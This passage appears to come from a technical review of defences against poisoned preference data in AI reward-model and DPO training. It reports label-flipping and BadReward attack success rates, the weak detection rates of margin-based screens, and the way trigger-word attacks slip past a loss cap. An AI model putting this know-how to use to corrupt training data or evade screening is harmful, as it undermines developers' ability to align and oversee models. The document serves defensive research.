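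| Setting | Spectral outliers | High-loss removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons, LLaMA-7B | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots (MuJoCo) | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Much better in two of three environments |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | About as good as ALIBI | Most consistent, but limited |
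| Amazon ratings | Little effect | Little effect | With 10% of labels flipped, success fell from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

In the first setting, the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels and succeeded every time, both at promoting the answer that a clean reward model ranked lowest and at demoting the one it ranked highest. All three defences left the attack nearly 100% effective. The attack also affected the finished assistant, which chose a randomly picked target answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, compared with less than 1% without an attack.

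Wu and colleagues think this dataset was so vulnerable because many of its answers are identical, which meant an attacker could flip the labels on everything resembling the target. About 70 people labelled the dataset, so if they did equal amounts of work, 0.3% of the labels is about a fifth of one person's output. Before training, an owner could look for large clusters of near-identical answers and check their labels first.

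The result covers one dataset, an attacker who saw all of it, and defences that mostly weren't designed for comparisons, so it doesn't show that every screen must fail on a language model. Later researchers have tested detectors that start from a clean reward model, and have designed training methods for preference data.

### Clean reward models tested on poisoned images

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the cleaner version of the margin check on preferences between images. Their attack, BadReward, slightly changes an image so that it looks ordinary to people, but the software that turns images into numbers encodes it as something else. For example, a picture for a prompt about a "CEO" might look normal but be encoded much like a picture of a bald man. Raters then honestly prefer this image to a worse one. In a small test, a majority of three people did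 so for 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as odd.

The researchers trained a reward model on clean data and set every threshold on separate clean pairs. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, for which random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector measures | AUROC | Poison caught at a 1% false-positive rate | At 5% |
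|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the chosen image from typical images | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Distance of the difference between the two images from typical differences | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Low reward for the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Low reward margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Neither reward-based detector caught more than 8.6% of the poison at a 5% false-positive rate. The reward margin had the higher AUROC but caught only 4.5%, slightly less than flagging 5% of pairs at random. AUROC covers the whole range of scores, while a strict threshold flags only the extremes. Poisoned pairs had somewhat lower margins than clean ones on average, but few had extremely low margins.

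Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons are poisoned and the owner uses the better of the two reward detectors. It flags 86 poisoned comparisons and 4,950 honest ones. Removing all the flagged comparisons lowers the poisoned share only from 1% to 0.96%. If experts instead review each flagged comparison for four minutes, they spend about 3.9 hours per poisoned comparison found, compared with 6.7 hours if they review comparisons at random.

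Duan and colleagues warn that the detector in the first row, which looks more promising, may have picked up on the program that generated the poisoned images, since the clean ones came from 18 different programs. Two other detectors, which flag points that are easy to separate from the rest, did worse than chance.

This attack is harder for a margin check to detect than label flipping, because the labels are correct and only the images are false. The results therefore don't show how many flipped text labels a clean reward model would catch. They do show that a clean model and a careful threshold aren't enough when an attacker can submit the answers as well as judge them.

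### Looking inside the reward model

A reward margin is a single number, so a preference for safer answers can cancel out a preference for shorter ones. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, separate these influences with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 16,384 features with 64 active at a time. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity in all chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and all rejected answers ($h_i^-$) and calculated

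$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activity per feature, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature has a total activity of 30 in chosen answers and 10 in rejected ones, and $C$ is 10, it scores 0.4.

GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. Each comparison's own score measures how much more safety-related activity its chosen answer has than its rejected one, adjusted for length. A strongly negative score suggests that the rater chose the less safe answer. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring comparisons from a set of about 102,000 and trained new reward models on the rest:

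| Comparisons removed | Safety score, 1-billion-parameter model | Safety score, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% with the lowest reward margins | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| 4% with the lowest feature scores | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| 10% with the lowest feature scores | 93.4 | 95.8 |

Feature scores did better than reward margins, but the gains are small. Even random removal raised the smaller model's score by 0.7 points, so differences of that size could be chance. The result also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Without an extra round of training on safety data, removing 4% lowered the smaller model's score to 90.3.

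These datasets contained no planted attack. An owner using the method against the storage company would need a feature that responds to product recommendations, and would have to think to look for it. The features also come from a reward model trained on the suspect data, so they may already reflect the poison.

### Capping the pull of an unexpected label

Instead of deciding which labels to remove, an owner can train in a way that limits how much any unexpected label matters. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduce a method called R3M that gives each comparison its own correction, $\delta_i$. If $m_i$ is the reward margin and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the function that turns a margin into a probability, the loss for one comparison is

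$$-\log \sigma(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|$$

A positive correction makes a surprising label more probable, so the model's scores don't have to change as much to fit it. The penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, prevents training from using corrections to fit every label.

To find the best correction, set the slope of the loss with respect to $\delta_i$ to zero:

$$-\bigl(1-\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)\bigr) + \lambda = 0$$

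Solving this gives $\delta_i = \log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise, which is the formula in the paper. A label's pull on the scores is $1-\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)$, and the equation above says that this equals $\lambda$ whenever the correction is positive. When the correction is zero, the pull is the ordinary $1-\sigma(m_i)$, which is then no greater than $\lambda$. So

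$$\text{pull} = \min\bigl(1-\sigma(m_i),\ \lambda\bigr)$$

| Reward margin of the label | Ordinary pull | Pull with $\lambda = 0.5$ | Pull with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In ordinary training, flipping a label changes the total pull by 1. With a cap of 0.5, flipping the label on a pair whose scores differ by 3 changes it by only 0.55. The cap therefore helps most when the model has already learned from honest data elsewhere which answer is better.

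Capping a comparison's effect doesn't help when most of the model's information about a question comes from false labels. In the example of the 100 raters who judged the same two answers about phone photos, 73 preferred A. An attacker has to rewrite 24 labels to put B ahead, with or without a cap of 0.5, because the cap weakens both sides' unexpected labels equally. The cap does make the majority's view look stronger, raising A's lead in the honest data from 0.99 to 1.48 points. Trimming votes similarly made a majority look more united without changing the winner.

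The cap is also weak against attacks that use a secret word. If nearly every comparison containing the word has a false label, the model soon learns to predict those labels, their margins turn positive, and the cap no longer applies to them.

### What happened when researchers used the cap

Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on artificial preferences. In their harshest test, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. The shares in the second and third rows follow from the paper's formula.

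| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah, ordinary / capped | Ant, ordinary / capped | Hopper, ordinary / capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

The capped method did better in eight of the nine cases, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the ten runs. With a quarter of the labels flipped, both methods failed badly.

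They also combined the cap with DPO on Llama 2 7B, using real human preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet judged how often the trained model's answer beat that of the starting model:

| Training method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO, then removal of low-margin comparisons and retraining | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with the cap | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Removing comparisons helped with summaries but seems to have hurt dialogue, and it required training twice. The cap improved both. It applied to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude agreed with the labels on these comparisons less often than with other labels. The cap kept its advantage when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of labels at random, but a targeted attacker wouldn't choose which labels to flip at random.

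### What the theory says about a corrupted share

The paper's theorem limits the average squared error in the score differences. With $s$ false labels among $n$ comparisons and $M$ possible combinations of prompt and answer, it is at most

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0M}{n}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is a number that can't exceed 1/4 and gets smaller as scores vary more widely. The second part shrinks as the owner collects more comparisons of the same answers. The first part depends on the share of false labels, $s/n$, and doesn't shrink if that share stays the same. If 0.5% of the labels are false, the first part alone is at least 1.28, which allows a typical error of more than one point. That is enough to wipe out answer A's one-point lead over B.

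The theorem also doesn't show that the cap helps; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. The theorem sets the penalty to $1/n$ in a loss averaged over all comparisons, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 1 in the formula above. A label's pull never exceeds 1, so every correction is zero and the method becomes ordinary training.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai, who calculated how far one flipped label can shift DPO, have also proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They use the same simplified model, where the possible effect of a flip is DPO's drift penalty $\beta$ times the distance between the lists of numbers that describe the two answers. This effect doesn't depend on which answer the rater chose, so the dataset's owner can calculate it before training without knowing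 which labels are false.

Their Trim-K method removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible effects, where $K$ is the most flips the owner expects. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest effect among $N$ comparisons and $\delta$ is the largest effect left after trimming, no set of up to $K$ flips can move the average pull on the model away from that of clean DPO by more than

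$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first fraction covers the honest information that trimming may remove, and the second covers flips among the remaining comparisons. Suppose $K$ is 1,000, $N$ is 100,000, the removed comparisons have an average effect of 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.14. The limit is then 0.0043.

But flips have a limited effect on ordinary DPO too. A thousand of them can shift its average pull by at most 1,000 × 0.15 / 100,000 = 0.0015. The guarantee for trimming is always looser than this bound, because it contains the same sum plus other terms. Trimming can still do better in practice if the removed comparisons resemble the rest, and Yang and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rank the methods. Like the theorem for R3M, theirs gives a limit that grows with the corrupted share and doesn't disappear with more data. It also fails if the owner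 sets $K$ too low.

The tests used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped. The next table shows how far each resulting model was from one trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence (0 means identical). For the second attack, all three methods also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Attack | No trimming | Trimming | Softer trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
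| Flips the comparisons with the largest possible effects | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips labels to produce a chosen target model | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Trimming worked very well against an attacker who flipped exactly the comparisons it removes, but it reduced the distance by only 9% against the targeted attacker. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, both kinds of trimming beat plain DPO when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of labels. At smaller shares, the information lost could outweigh the benefit. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, and reaching it in the 200-rater pool would take 60 people who lie on every comparison. An owner worried about six accounts should therefore be cautious about trimming, especially as the main experiments trained a simple model on 384 numbers per comparison, not a full language model.

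### Training for the worst plausible labels

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, take a different approach to uncertain data. Their version of DPO looks for the model that does best under the worst plausible change to the labels, the wording of prompts, and the share of data from each group. For labels, the owner chooses a number $\rho$, the largest share that could be wrong on any given comparison. If the recorded label has a margin of $m$, the worst case adds this to its loss:

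$$\rho \max(0, m)$$

because reversing a label changes its ordinary loss by exactly $m$. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, training stops widening the score difference once the model is 90% confident, at a margin of about 2.2.

This makes the model less overconfident, but it has no effect on labels with negative margins. A false label with a margin of −1 still pulls with a strength of 0.73, whereas R3M with a cap of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.50.

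Whether $\rho$ covers an attack depends on how the owner assigns comparisons. If 3% of raters lie about backups and the owner assigns work at random, any backup comparison has a 3% chance of a false label, so a $\rho$ of 0.03 is enough. If the liars write their own prompts, every label on those prompts is false. The owner would then need a $\rho$ of 1, and the safest model would rate every pair of answers as equal.

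The protection for groups could backfire, because training gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst, and that group may be dishonest raters rather than a neglected minority. If the owner treats each labelling vendor as a group and allows weights to shift by up to 10 percentage points, a corrupt vendor with 3% of the data could get 13% of the weight.

Jian and Yang prove that, as the owner collects more data, the trained model approaches the one that unlimited data from the same sources would produce. The error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so if 5% of the labels from those sources are false, more data will bring the model closer to one trained on unlimited data with 5% false labels.

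### Rare labels that are correct

Suppose two raters choose B because answer A's instructions delete photos on the phone they own. The reward model wasn't trained on any examples of this problem and scores A three points higher. Both labels therefore have a margin of −3, the same as labels from the storage company's raters on this comparison. A margin threshold flags both, and a cap of 0.1 cuts each label's pull from 0.95 to 0.10, so it would take nine or ten such labels to have the effect of one uncapped label.

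Any rule based on what the model expects will have this problem, because developers collect preferences partly to correct the model's mistakes. Trimming by possible effect can also discard useful data, because it removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which may include the only examples of a dangerous answer next to a safe one. Shi and colleagues think that removing comparisons stopped helping beyond a few percent because it discarded rare but informative cases.

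Before removing any flagged labels, the owner can have experts judge 100 of them to estimate how many good labels would be lost. If the experts uphold 60, removing the whole batch would discard more good labels than bad ones. The upheld labels should go back into the training data at full weight, since they may be the only ones from which the model can learn about that phone.
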